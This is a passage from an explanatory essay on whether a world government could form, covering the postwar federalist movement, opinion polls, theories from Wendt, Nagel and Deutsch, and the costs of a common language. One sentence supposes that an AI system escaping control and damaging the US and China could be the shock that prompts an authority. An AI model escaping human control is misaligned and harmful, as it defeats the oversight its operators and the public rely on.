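People have tried only once to build a mass movement for a world government. The pacifists Rosika Schwimmer and Lola Maverick Lloyd founded the Campaign for World Government in 1937, but the idea became popular only during and just after the Second World War. In February 1947 five American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, which Einstein supported. That summer more than fifty organisations from many countries met at Montreux in Switzerland and agreed on six principles, listed in *New Thinking on an Old Dream*. They wanted a world government that would disarm nations, raise its own taxes, apply its laws directly to individuals and own all atomic development.

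Other supporters drafted world constitutions. A committee led by Robert Hutchins, who headed the University of Chicago, published one in 1948. The same year Garry Davis, a former American bomber pilot who had renounced his citizenship, interrupted a UN session in Paris to demand a world government. By 1950 more than 750,000 people had registered with his movement as world citizens.

The movement also reached American legislatures. In 1949 six states, including California and New Jersey, asked for a convention to amend the US Constitution so that the country could join a world federation. More than a hundred members of the House of Representatives, among them the future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution that would have made developing the UN into a world federation a basic aim of American foreign policy, but Congress never adopted it.

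The Soviet Union had no comparable movement, and the plan could not work without its government's agreement. The Soviet lawyer E. A. Korovin wrote that supporters of a world parliament hoped to use its majority to dictate to everyone else. Americans feared that communists would take over a world government from within. The failure of the Baruch Plan had already suggested that neither side would trust a common authority with atomic weapons. Once the Korean War began in June 1950, few people thought a federation was possible soon. Several American states withdrew their resolutions.

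Public support outlasted the campaign. Russell cited a Gallup poll in 1950 in which more than half of Americans favoured a world government. In March 1951, nine months into the Korean War, 49% of Americans still wanted to turn the UN into a world government with control over all nations' armed forces, including their own, and 36% didn't, according to polls quoted by Overcoming Bias. This is striking because giving up control of their own forces was the most painful sacrifice, and the question mentioned it explicitly. But respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, and neither party made world government its policy.

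The movement failed even though it had written constitutions. In 1968 more than 200 people from 27 countries met in Switzerland and West Germany to begin drafting another, which an assembly in Innsbruck adopted in 1977. Its supporters still hold sessions of a provisional world parliament. No government has given it any power, just as no German army obeyed the parliament of 1849.

### What people say now

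*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) provides the best recent evidence on public opinion. Ghassim and Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021. Each person saw one randomly chosen description of a world government and rated how strongly they supported or opposed it, with no neutral option. Some saw only the words "world government". Others read that it would be democratic, that it would deal only with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, or both.

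| Description | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as Covid-19 | 72% | 74% |

Because people were randomly assigned a description, the wording must have caused most of the difference. People apparently dislike the phrase "world government" more than they dislike a limited, elected world government. But even the limited version would have the right and power to handle poverty, far more than a skeleton authority would do.

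The United States was the only country where most people rejected every version. There, 55% opposed a democratic world government limited to global issues, and 70% opposed a world government when the question didn't describe it. In China, 71% supported the democratic, limited version, though only 6% did so strongly. Support was generally higher in poorer, less free and less powerful countries. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in powerful countries may fear losing their privileges, which fits the American result.

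These answers are a poor guide to how people would vote after a real campaign. Respondents didn't have to accept foreign inspectors, a new tax or a limit on their country's army, and they heard no arguments against the idea. The surveys were online, so they missed many of the poorest people. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* also found that most people in 17 countries don't regard present global governance as highly undemocratic. They may like the idea of an elected world government without feeling much need to replace what exists.

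Polls on more limited proposals also show broad support. In 2006–07, large majorities across 19 nations and territories wanted the UN to have a standing peacekeeping force and to regulate the arms trade. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a UN parliamentary assembly, reports consistent support for binding global decisions over voluntary agreements. The polls suggest that in most countries public hostility isn't what prevents a limited authority. The United States is an important exception, because a treaty there needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In March 1920 the treaty that would have taken the country into the League of Nations won 49 votes to 35, seven short of two-thirds.

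### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt thinks a world state will eventually form even if bargains and campaigns fail. Part of his argument is that states that fear each other compete to improve their arms, which makes war more destructive and strengthens the case for a common authority. He doesn't think this is enough, because of deterrence and because states that distrust each other may be unable to create an authority even if all would benefit from it. He thinks that whom people regard as "us" also has to change.

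Wendt finds this in what the philosopher Hegel called the struggle for recognition. To recognise someone is to accept that they have rights and that you can't treat them as you please. People want this for themselves and for their nations, and sometimes risk their lives for it. Unequal recognition is unstable, because those denied equal recognition resist. It also gives the stronger side little satisfaction, because respect means little when it comes from someone you think worthless. When two sides recognise each other as equals, they begin to form a common "we".

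Wendt describes five stages. Each of the first four is unstable because it leaves a problem unsolved, and only the last is stable:

- In a system of states, everyone is an enemy without rights. Strong states conquer weak ones, and equals wear each other out until they accept each other's existence.
- In a society of states, governments recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As weapons improve, citizens become less willing to die for a province.
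- In a world society, states settle their disputes peacefully, but nobody has promised to help the victim if one of them turns aggressive.
- Under collective security, all members defend any member that is attacked. A state can still leave and rearm, and sovereignty still includes the right to decide one day that foreigners no longer count.
- In a world state, a common authority enforces everyone's recognition and no member can withdraw it.

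The stages needn't come in strict order, and the world can slip back for a time. Wendt guessed in 2003 that the process would take "100–200(?) years", or until about 2100 to 2200, though he said the theory did not depend on the date. Wendt (2015) still defended the thesis in a lecture at Hiram College.

It is hard to say what would prove Wendt wrong. He argues that even if Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the 1940s, their subjects would either have rebelled, restarting the process, or won equal recognition, completing it. Because his theory fits both outcomes, it gives little basis for predicting which one would happen. Wendt accepts that no evidence can be decisive before the process is complete, but suggests testing the theory on how existing states formed.

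Recent history also fits the opposite of Wendt's conclusion. Many peoples who struggled for recognition after 1945 wanted a state of their own, and UN membership grew from 51 to 193. Lee (2017) draws on Hegel to argue that a state whose citizens are free and reconciled at home may become more assertive abroad, because it cares more about its honour. If so, freedom and reconciliation at home could strengthen the attachment to sovereignty that Wendt expects to weaken.

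Other critics focus on the word "inevitable". In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon and Wendt (2005) debated whether the theory leaves enough room for human choice. Wendt was known for arguing that anarchy is what states make of it, and Shannon thought that people who can make anarchy peaceful can also choose to stop short of a world state. *Emergence of World Statehood* calls the recognition story instructive but its scientific status unclear, and prefers an open-ended account. That seems the better way to use the theory, because it gives a reason why sovereignty might weaken over a long time but can't support a forecast for the 2050s. The law professor Eric Posner likewise wrote in 2006 that a world state at least a century away had no relevant short-term implications.

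### Nagel's unjust beginning

Wendt expects a stable world state to rest on equal recognition, but the philosopher Thomas Nagel expected unjust global institutions to come first. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argued that people owe each other full social and economic justice only when they live under a common authority that makes rules in their name. No such authority exists for the world. Nagel thought powerful states wouldn't create one in order to be fair to everybody else, but might create effective institutions that served their own interests. People subject to those institutions could then make demands of them, and might gradually force them to become more just.

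The history of national governments gives Nagel some support. English kings built a strong central state long before most of their subjects could vote for a parliament. The American constitution of 1787 protected slavery, and later generations used and amended it to end slavery and extend the vote. The Security Council is less encouraging, because its founders gave themselves permanent seats in 1945 and the same five countries hold them more than eighty years later. These countries need little from those that want reform, so they face less pressure to share power than kings did once they needed their subjects' taxes and soldiers.

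If Nagel is right, a skeleton authority would be easier to form but harder to justify. A few powerful countries could start one without waiting for a fair division of votes. Other countries would have to accept it in the hope that it improved, and its power over dangerous technology might leave them little leverage to improve it.

### Extrapolating to one state

Some researchers have tried to use very long trends to estimate when a world state might form. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BCE, compared with about 200 today. He and others projected this kind of decline forward to the point when only one would remain.

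| Researcher | What they projected | Approximate date for a single polity |
|---|---|---|
| Raoul Naroll (1967) | Growth of the largest empires | 2200 |
| Robert Carneiro (1978) | Fall in the number of independent polities | 2300 |
| Louis Marano (1973) | Growth of the largest empires | 3500 |
| Rein Taagepera (1997) | Fall in the number of polities, allowing for their size | 4000 |

The dates differ by some 1,800 years because they are very sensitive to small choices in the calculation. If the number of polities fell at a steady rate from 600,000 to 200 over three thousand years, it halved about every 260 years. Getting from 200 to one at that rate would take about two thousand more years, until around the year 4000. If there were only 100,000 polities in 1000 BCE, which nobody can rule out, the date would be after 4500. Carneiro's date is much earlier because it is based on a decline that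 sped up over time. The starting date also matters, because the number of polities has risen since 1945.

The trend isn't smooth either. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* reports that polities grow and decline in cycles, and that the long-term increase in size comes from occasional leaps. It identifies 24 leaps in five regions since the early Bronze Age, or roughly one every two centuries. Most of the fall in the number of polities came from large ones absorbing small ones, often by force. A merger of the United States and China would also lower the number by one, but it would be a very different kind of event from the absorption of a village.

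Jebari and Adler also cite trends to suggest that a world system is more likely to take centuries than millennia. World trade rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022, and international institutions multiplied. John Mearsheimer, who thinks states mainly seek power in order to survive, objects that institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and don't restrain them. He also thinks oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that modern weapons reach much further than the British Empire's did. They are probably right about oceans, but more trade doesn't mean governments are ready to share control of their weapons. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

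### What would have to be different by the 2050s

None of these long trends gives a good reason to expect a world authority within 30 years. The faster precedents came after a shock, when a coalition was strong enough to act on it. Roosevelt and Churchill stated their aims in August 1941, and the wartime allies had a UN Charter in force by October 1945. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council took 17 days to order every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In both cases the strongest states agreed with each other and imposed few new limits on themselves.

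Covid-19 was a large shock, but the strongest states blamed each other for it, and the cooperation that followed was weak. When powerful states agree without a shock, shared institutions tend to grow slowly, as in Europe after the 1950s. A skeleton authority by the 2050s would therefore probably need both a shock and a coalition. The shock would be unusual, because it would have to frighten leaders in Washington and Beijing without looking like an attack by the other side, and leave both governments able to negotiate. An AI system that escaped control and damaged both countries might meet these conditions, but an AI-assisted attack by one on the other would probably start an arms race or a war.

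A coalition might not need the shock if it controlled something that everyone else needed. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold most of the supply chain for advanced chips, and could offer access to countries that accepted inspection. The American states dealt with Rhode Island in this way. Such an offer could bring in many smaller countries, but China is large enough to build its own supply chain, and would have the time and motive to do so. To bind China as well, an authority would need China as a founder, with a share of control that the American public and at least a third of the Senate might find hard to accept.

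Once the main powers wanted an authority, 30 years would be ample time to build it. The American states replaced their league in eight years, and the wartime allies founded the UN in about four. It is harder to predict whether the United States and China will want such an authority at the same time, and the history of federations is no basis for estimating how often that happens.

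## Whether global communications create a world political community

Earlier federations formed without global communications, but some people think such communications will do much to create a world authority. In their view, if people everywhere share the same news, ideas and friends, they may come to see themselves as one public, and the American and Chinese governments would have to follow them.

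Nearly every new communications technology has raised hopes of a world political community. When the first transatlantic telegraph cable was laid in 1858, the American writers Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick thought old hostilities between nations could no longer survive. But in 1870 Bismarck helped start the war with France by publishing a shortened telegram that made a diplomatic exchange look like an insult. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan popularised the phrase "global village" in the 1960s, but he expected the village to be quarrelsome because everybody would be involved in everybody else's affairs.

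The American physicist Michio Kaku sees the internet as an early institution of a planetary civilisation. He ranks civilisations by the energy they control, with humanity at Type 0 and a "Type I" civilisation controlling the energy of its whole planet. He told Leonard (2011), in *Michio Kaku looks to the physics of the future*, that the internet is the beginning of a Type I telephone system, and that the most dangerous period comes just before Type I, when people can already destroy all life on Earth. Futurismic's *Dr. Michio Kaku* lists other signs he has pointed to, including the European Union and a worldwide youth culture, though he also sees a backlash. In *The Next Stage of Human Civilization*, Kaku expected humanity to reach Type I within 100 years. But his scale measures only energy, so a Type I civilisation could still have 200 states, and people can share a telephone system while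 remaining enemies.

### The "Globa" forecast

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis (2011) gave a much more definite forecast. In an essay written in January 2011, he predicted a democratic world state, "Globa", by about 2050. His argument has six links:

- **Speed.** The internet gets twice as fast every year, so it will be a billion times faster in 30 years and a trillion times faster in 40.
- **Media.** Everyone can then receive the whole world's media, as life-size 3D images with the emotional force of a meeting in person. He expected English to spread with them as the common language.
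- **Ideas.** People compare their customs with other countries' and drop the ones that seem worse. Governments can no longer indoctrinate their citizens.
- **Democracy.** Satellites broadcast lessons to poor people, who buy cheap receivers, on the black market if necessary. As they join the middle class, they demand a say in government. At two new democracies a year, the whole world is democratic within 40 years.
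- **Peace.** Democracies don't fight each other, and world opinion restrains their leaders. If citizens learn that 95% of other countries oppose a policy, they think again, and so do the people they elected.
- **Merger.** Small economic blocs have to combine to compete with large ones, until one bloc covers the planet. The United States would have to merge with the rest of the Americas, with Europe, or with both.

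De Garis wasn't sure that Globa would survive. He expected humanity to split over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than people, and feared a civil war that would kill billions. So even by his account, a world state might fail to control the most dangerous technology.

### Deutsch on contact and community

The political scientist Karl Deutsch gave this hope a theoretical basis. In *Nationalism and Social Communication* (1953), he described a people as a group whose members communicate more easily, and about more subjects, with each other than with outsiders. This helps explain how millions of strangers can feel they belong together. If newspapers, railways and schools could form a nation out of scattered villages, better communications might eventually form a political community out of the whole world.

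But Adler and Barnett explain in *Security Communities* that Deutsch looked at whether contact between societies was growing relative to contact within them, so his theory doesn't imply that more contact always brings people together. Suppose a tenth of people's contacts are foreign. If foreign contacts then grow tenfold and domestic ones a hundredfold, only about 1% will be foreign, and on Deutsch's measure the societies will have moved apart.

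Online friendships are mostly domestic. In 2011 Johan Ugander and colleagues studied 721 million Facebook users and found that 84% of friendships joined people in the same country. Americans were about a fifth of the users, so if users had chosen friends without regard to borders, only about a fifth of an American's friends would have been American. Bogdan State and colleagues later found that email between countries clustered along cultural lines, even after accounting for factors such as distance.

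Deutsch also distinguished between drawing people into wider contact and making them more alike. If contact grows faster than similarity, people mainly notice how they differ. Scots have shared a language and a national broadcaster with the English for about a century, yet 45% of Scottish voters chose independence in 2014. The internet has brought billions of people into contact within one generation, much faster than cultures usually merge.

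In *Medieval Unity and the Economic Conditions for an International Civilization*, Deutsch looked to the Middle Ages as one of the last periods with some real international unity. Educated Europeans then shared a church and a learned language, but their rulers kept fighting each other.

In his best-known work on peace, from 1957, he and his colleagues studied the countries around the North Atlantic. They called a group of people a "security community" if its members were confident of settling their disputes without fighting. In an amalgamated security community, separate states merge under a common government, as the American states did. In a pluralistic one, such as that of the United States and Canada, states keep their own governments but share basic values, respond to each other's needs and can predict each other's behaviour. Deutsch and his colleagues found the pluralistic kind easier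 to create and preserve, according to an essay in E-International Relations.

Contact between countries may not lead to a world government, because where it makes war unthinkable, it also removes the main reason to form one. Canadians who don't fear an American invasion, for example, have little need of a common government to prevent it. A pluralistic security community does less about dangers from private groups, but it at least makes joint inspections easier to negotiate.

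Adler and Barnett admire Deutsch but criticise him for counting messages and trade without asking what they meant to the people involved, and for neglecting governments, elites and international organisations. Those omissions matter because distrust between governments can reduce contact at least as easily as contact can build trust. In 2019–20 about 370,000 Chinese students were at American universities, and the United States and China traded hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year, yet both countries were preparing for a possible war with each other. By 2024–25 the number of students had fallen to about 266,000.

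### Whether people feel like citizens of the world

Opinion polls can make world citizenship look very popular. In a 2016 poll of more than 20,000 people in 18 countries, over half saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country (World Economic Forum, 2016). This was the first time in 15 years of polling that a majority had done so. The share was 73% in Nigeria, 71% in China and 67% in India, but in industrialised countries it had been falling since 2009.

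The result depends heavily on the question. When the same poll asked people to choose their most important identity from five, 52% chose national citizenship, according to Quartz's *Survey*. The *Survey* also reports that the share of people identifying as global citizens in Nigeria, China, Peru and India had risen by 13 to 20 points in one year. People's deepest loyalties rarely change that fast, so the answers may partly reflect optimism about their country's place in the world. China's high figure is also odd if foreign media create world citizens, since its government blocks so much foreign media.

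Longer series don't show a steady rise either. In World Values Survey data up to 2022, identification with the world rose and fell, then dropped sharply in the most recent years. The Conversation's *Are you more of a nationalist or a cosmopolitan?* argues from the same survey that people who put the world's interests above their nation's hardly exist. But the sociologist Liqun Cao found that American support for cosmopolitan views rose between 1982 and 2017, though the gap between age groups widened. If younger Americans keep these views as they age, support could continue to grow, but people can support openness without being willing to obey a world body.

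The largest attempt to measure the effect of global media is by the political scientists Norris and Inglehart (2009), in *Cosmopolitan Communications*, who used surveys from 90 societies. They argue that four "firewalls" protect national cultures:

- some countries import little foreign media;
- some governments censor it;
- many people are too poor to get it;
- people learn values from their families, schools and communities, and don't simply adopt what they see on a screen.

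Norris and Inglehart ranked countries by how open they were to global communications, then compared people who regularly followed the news with people who didn't. In a lecture printed in the Open Estonia Foundation's *Cosmopolitan Communications* (2012), Norris reported that news users trusted people of other nationalities and religions more, especially in open countries. A country's openness mattered more than whether a person followed the news, and people who used little news in an open society were more trusting than heavy users in a closed one. There were exceptions, such as the Netherlands, which was among the most open countries but whose people showed only moderate trust in outsiders.

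The effect of news on nationalism is less clear. Norris said that news weakened national feeling, but Schäfer (2010), in *Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, Cosmopolitan Communications*, a review of the book, reports that news users were both more trusting of outsiders and more nationalistic. The same person can be both, and Zuckerman (2009), in *Pippa Norris on globalization and communication*, says he has met many people who are fiercely proud of their country and excited to be citizens of the world. If such people are common, more people could come to see themselves as world citizens without becoming less attached to national sovereignty.

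These studies also can't show that the news caused the trust, because people who are curious about foreigners may choose to follow the news. The survey recorded whether people had used each medium in the past week, but not what they saw or read. Norris and Inglehart could compare surveys from 1981 to 2005 for 11 countries. Communications became more open and values changed in all 11, but large differences remained between the more and less open societies. Schäfer notes that Norris and Inglehart thought this looked more like polarisation than convergence.

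Estonia's history shows how foreign media can strengthen a nation. Under Soviet rule, many Estonians watched Finnish television and listened to the BBC and the Voice of America. The broadcasts connected them to the wider world, but they used their freedom to leave the Soviet Union and restore their own state in 1991. They later joined the European Union, so they did not object to shared institutions in principle.

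At the same forum, the Estonian social scientist Marju Lauristin said that television once showed people in different countries the same pictures, whereas the internet lets each person live in a small world of their own. People may have friends on several continents without sharing a view of the world with their neighbours.

### De Garis's forecast after fifteen years

The spread of internet access has held up better than any other part of the Globa forecast. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) estimates that about a third of the world's people were online in 2011 and about three-quarters, or 6 billion, in 2025, but only about 23% in low-income countries. Internet speeds grew much more slowly than de Garis expected. Doubling every year would have made connections about 16,000 times faster by 2025, but typical home connections became perhaps 50 times faster. The slower growth hardly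 damages his argument, because ordinary video can bring foreign news and films to anyone whose government allows them.

Many governments restrict their citizens' access to the internet. China has blocked Facebook since 2009 and every language edition of Wikipedia since 2019. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reported in 2025 that internet freedom had declined for the fifteenth year in a row. Democracies restrict foreign platforms too. India banned the Chinese video app TikTok in 2020, and the United States passed a law in 2024 to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business. Most networks still use the same technical standards, so the internet has broken up mainly in what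 people can see and do on it.

De Garis was partly right about smuggled receivers. By most estimates, Iranians have brought in tens of thousands of terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service. Iran made using them a crime in 2025. But Starlink belongs to one American company, which decides where to offer service and has never offered it in China.

De Garis's forecast for democracy has proved wrong. He expected two new democracies a year, which would have added nearly 30 by now. At the end of 2024, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, counted fewer democracies (88) than autocracies (91) for the first time in about two decades. It estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies, compared with about half in the early 2010s. India accounts for much of that increase because V-Dem has classified it as an autocracy since 2017, a classification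 many Indians would dispute. Even without India, there is no sign of the steady progress de Garis assumed.

Ideas can spread without changing governments. Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy’s long-term, but fragile appeal* reports that support for individual choice and equality has been growing worldwide even as democracy declines. People may want more freedom but be unable to make their rulers grant it, especially when the networks that spread these ideas also help the police find protest organisers.

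World opinion has also proved weaker than de Garis hoped. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Russia, which isn't a democracy, continued the war. The United States is a democracy, but it has kept its trade embargo on Cuba even though the Assembly has condemned it every year since 1992. The 2024 vote was 187 to 2, well above the 95% opposition that was supposed to make citizens think again, but most American voters probably never heard of the vote.

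The blocs have not been merging into larger ones. Britain has left the European Union, and half the members of the Union of South American Nations suspended their participation in 2018. The essay's economic argument was doubtful from the start, because small countries can reach large markets through trade agreements. Switzerland and Norway are among the richest countries in the world, and neither has joined the European Union. Both also rank near the top of Norris and Inglehart's index of openness to global communications.

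### Inspection, compliance and loyalty

Communications have done much more to help authorities govern at a distance than to make people loyal to those authorities. Before the telegraph, a letter from London took about a month to reach India. After 1870 a telegram took hours, so ministers in London could supervise officials in India much more closely. But Indian nationalists used the telegraph, the railways and newspapers to organise against British rule, which ended in 1947.

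A world authority could inspect far more cheaply now than in 1946. The organisation set up under the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world, which send data to Vienna. It detected all six North Korean tests, even though the treaty has never come into force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

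Inspectors can also watch nuclear plants through cameras and electronic seals, but only while the host country leaves them in place. Iran disconnected 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022, three years before the bombing of its nuclear sites. Cameras inside a plant and monitors on AI chips need the host country's consent, unlike earthquake sensors outside its borders. Better communications therefore help most with activities that outsiders can detect without that consent.

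A skeleton authority could probably do most of its work without much public loyalty, because it would deal with governments and a small number of companies and laboratories. Few people have strong feelings about the ITU, which began in 1865 as a union of telegraph administrations, yet governments follow its rules on radio frequencies because their signals would otherwise interfere with one another. The European Union asks much more of its members, and national courts and officials apply its law every day, although only a few per cent of people in its own surveys call themselves only European, with no national identity.

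Loyalty becomes more important when obedience requires a sacrifice. If the authority ordered the United States to close an AI project, a president who refused could present the order as foreign interference, and the authority would have to rely on other countries' taxpayers and soldiers to enforce it. Enough people in those countries and in the United States would have to think the rule was fair and that rivals were obeying it too, though they would not have to see themselves as citizens of the world first. Reliable inspection can help persuade them that rivals are obeying.

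A world state would need a much stronger sense of community, because a world majority could outvote a whole nation on its taxes, its schools or the use of the world's only army. People rarely accept such decisions for long from voters they regard as foreigners.

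## Whether a world authority needs a common language

Voters who lose an election accept the result more easily if they could follow the debate and take part in it. Most voters in a world state couldn't, because fewer than a fifth of the world's people speak English, the most widely known language. Some people conclude that a world authority has to wait for a common language, while others think translation is enough.

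### Why self-government might depend on a shared language

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that nature keeps peoples apart through two differences, language and religion. He thought these differences caused hatred and gave rulers pretexts for war. But he expected peoples to agree increasingly on principles as they became more cultured, without giving up their languages. On his account, peace doesn't need a common language, though a merger of states would have to overcome the lack of one.

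The philosopher John Stuart Mill was more pessimistic in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought free institutions were "next to impossible" in a country made up of different nationalities, especially if they read and spoke different languages. He argued that each group has its own newspapers, trusts its own leaders and doesn't know what the others are hearing. When the government mistreats one group, another may side with the government in the hope of favours, and voters divided in this way can't combine to control a bad government.

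Mill worried even more about the army, because soldiers will fire on people they regard as foreigners. Austria kept Hungarian regiments in Italy and Italian ones in Hungary for this reason. If a world government had the only army, it could do the same everywhere.

But Mill thought a common language was neither necessary nor sufficient for people to feel like one nation. The Swiss felt like one nation despite their different languages and religions, while Sicilians felt separate from Naples although they spoke almost the same language. He thought a shared political history did most to unite people, and the world as a whole has little of that.

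The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka updated the argument in *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001), writing that "democratic politics is politics in the vernacular". Most people feel comfortable arguing about politics only in their own language. Following a debate full of slogans and allusions in a foreign language is much harder than ordering a meal, so debates that cross language lines tend to be limited to an educated elite. Belgium's leaders once hoped that citizens would read a Flemish newspaper in the morning and watch the French news at night, but according to Kymlicka, hardly anyone except intellectuals did.

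The French philosopher Condorcet saw the same danger in Latin. He thought it would have split people into two classes if scientists had kept using it. Yet he expected schools to teach everyone a new universal language as easily as their own. Kymlicka calls this unrealistic, and English today does look more like Latin than like the language Condorcet expected, since educated people learn it best.

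### Governments that work in several languages

Switzerland has four national languages, and its citizens vote on national questions several times a year. This counts against the view that democracy needs one language. Kymlicka replies that nearly every place in Switzerland works in only one language, so the Swiss are a federation of language communities more than a single multilingual public. That description is fair, but the communities still accept each other's votes, as the members of a world federation would need to do.

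India is a better test, because it has about a sixth of the world's people and no majority language. More than 640 million people voted in its 2024 election. The 1950 constitution made Hindi the official language of the central government and allowed English for only 15 years. As the deadline approached, dozens of people died in riots in the Tamil-speaking south, and a 1967 law let English continue indefinitely. India's experience shows that a huge democracy can work without a common language, and that trying to choose one can lead to deadly violence. But Indians had fought for independence together, and their elite already spoke English.

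Kymlicka's critics think he treats language barriers as too fixed. In *When Neither the Vernacular nor Esperanto Will Do*, Ives (2008) recounts the political theorist Daniele Archibugi's 2005 argument that democracy depends on people's willingness to overcome such barriers. Archibugi wanted India to support English more, alongside the local languages, and the EU's institutions to use only English and French. Willingness matters, but overcoming a language barrier this way takes much less effort for an English speaker than for a Bulgarian farmer.

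The UN works in six official languages. Language has had little to do with its failures over Syria or Iran, since the diplomats understood each other's vetoes.

### What translation costs

An institution that translates each of its *n* languages into every other has *n* × (*n* − 1) directions of translation. Relaying through a single language cuts this to 2 × (*n* − 1). For example, one interpreter translates an Estonian speech into English, and a colleague translates the English into Maltese.

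| Institution | Languages | Directions | Directions with one relay language |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| European Union | 24 | 552 | 46 |
| European Union with one more language | 25 | 600 | 48 |
| World parliament with 100 languages | 100 | 9,900 | 198 |

The EU often interprets a speech into English, French or German first, and then from that language into the listener's, according to the European Parliament's *Which languages are in use in the Parliament?* The extra step adds delay and a second chance of error. If each interpreter conveys 95% of what matters, the listener gets about 90%.

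A world body could afford to work in many languages if its members wanted it to. The European Union does so for roughly €1 billion a year, or a little over €2 per resident. The European Parliament has 24 interpreting booths and draws on 270 staff interpreters and about 1,500 others (Szabo, 2026). Each monthly session in Strasbourg needs 700 to 900 interpreters, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Multilingualism in the European Parliament* (2019). The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre, reports that the European Commission translates 2.2 million pages a year and that about 43% of the staff of the EU's Court of Justice work in language services.

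Finding enough skilled people is harder. Irish and Maltese will not have the same interpreting service as other languages in the European Parliament until at least 2029, partly because qualified staff are scarce, according to European Movement Ireland's *Just the facts Irish and multilingualism in the EU*. The EU saves effort by translating laws and key policy documents into all 24 languages while circulating some internal documents, such as memos, in as few as one, according to the European Commission's *Why we translate*.

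Using only English in the EU would save money but exclude many people. Gazzola (2016), in *Multilingual communication for whom?*, estimated that it would exclude between 45% and 79% of residents, depending on how well someone must know English to count as included. Democratic Audit's *A 'one-language' EU policy would foster elitism* (2016) notes that disadvantaged people would suffer most. Because EU law binds people directly, some could be punished under laws they can't read, which is hard to justify.

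The share of people excluded because they don't speak English should shrink. In a 2024 EU survey, 47% of Europeans said they could hold a conversation in English as a foreign language, compared with about 70% of those aged 15 to 24. These young people will be middle-aged by the 2050s.

### How English spreads

People have strong reasons to learn a language that others already know. *Words of the World* (2001), by the Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan, describes the world's 5,000 to 6,000 languages as a hierarchy. Some 98% are "peripheral", and less than a tenth of humanity uses them. About a hundred "central" languages, mostly national ones, are used in schools, courts and newspapers. A dozen "supercentral" languages, such as Arabic, Spanish and Swahili, connect speakers of the central ones, and English connects speakers of the supercentral ones. People mostly learn languages higher in the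 hierarchy than their own, so Welsh speakers learn English far more often than English speakers learn Welsh.

De Swaan measures a language's "communication value" by multiplying the share of people who speak it by the share of multilingual people who speak it. The same formula appears in *Language and culture in Transnational society* (2009). In a group of 100 people, for example, suppose 50 grow up speaking North, 30 South and 20 Port. If 10 northerners and 15 southerners learn Port, and 5 other southerners learn North, then 30 people are multilingual.

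| Language | Speakers out of 100 | Speakers among the 30 multilinguals | Communication value |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 55 | 15 | 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.28 |
| South | 30 | 20 | 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.20 |
| Port | 45 | 25 | 0.45 × 0.83 = 0.38 |

Port has a higher value than North despite having fewer speakers, because most bilingual people know Port and can pass messages between groups. Each new learner makes Port more useful to its other speakers, which encourages the next person to learn it.

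The measure is less useful for deciding what a particular person should learn. A southerner who knows only South could talk directly to 50 more people by learning North, but to only 30 more by learning Port. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues in *Europe's three language problems* that the simple chance of being able to use a language is about as good as this measure at predicting which languages people learn and remember.

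Van Parijs adds a second mechanism, which he calls "maximin". A speaker who wants everybody in a group to understand will pick the language that the least fluent listener knows best. Suppose four listeners would score 9, 9, 8 and 1 out of 10 in French, and 6, 5, 5 and 4 in English. Their French is better on average, but one of them couldn't follow it, so the speaker chooses English. All five then get some practice in English and none in French. Nobody has to like English for this to happen, and the larger and more varied the meeting, the more likely it is.

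De Swaan found that in the EU, "the more languages, the more English", because each new member country brings people who are unlikely to know French or German well. In EUobserver's *Multilingualism a ‘damned nuisance’ says Dutch academic*, he complained that having so many languages also prevents Europeans from sharing a public debate.

In his essay on Globa, de Garis expected these effects to make English the global language by about 2050. A child in the 2020s would see that 60% of the world's media were in English and decide to learn it. For the same reason, a minister in a small country would add English broadcasts to those in the local language. English's share would rise to 70%, more children would learn it, and eventually every country would broadcast in English.

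The dominance of English online has not grown as he predicted. W3Techs, a company that surveys websites, found English on a little over half of sites in the early 2010s and on about 49% in 2025. This counts sites, not how many people use them, but it shows no rise towards 70%. As more people come online, companies have more reason to serve them in Hindi, Indonesian or Portuguese.

The number of English speakers has grown more slowly than some experts expected. Ives cites estimates of about 250 million speakers in 1952 (about 10% of humanity) and a billion by 1995 (about 17%). Ethnologue, a reference work on languages, listed about 1.5 billion in 2025, or 18 to 19%, of whom fewer than 400 million were native speakers. These counts define a speaker differently, so the small rise in share since 1995 may not be exact. Ives also mentions a forecast that about half the world would know some English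 by 2015. That now looks much too high, even allowing for people who know only a few phrases.

English could still become the working language of every international meeting long before most people speak it. That would be unfair in its own way, because native speakers get for nothing an advantage that costs others years of study. In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), Van Parijs accepts English as the common language but proposes ways to share the burden:

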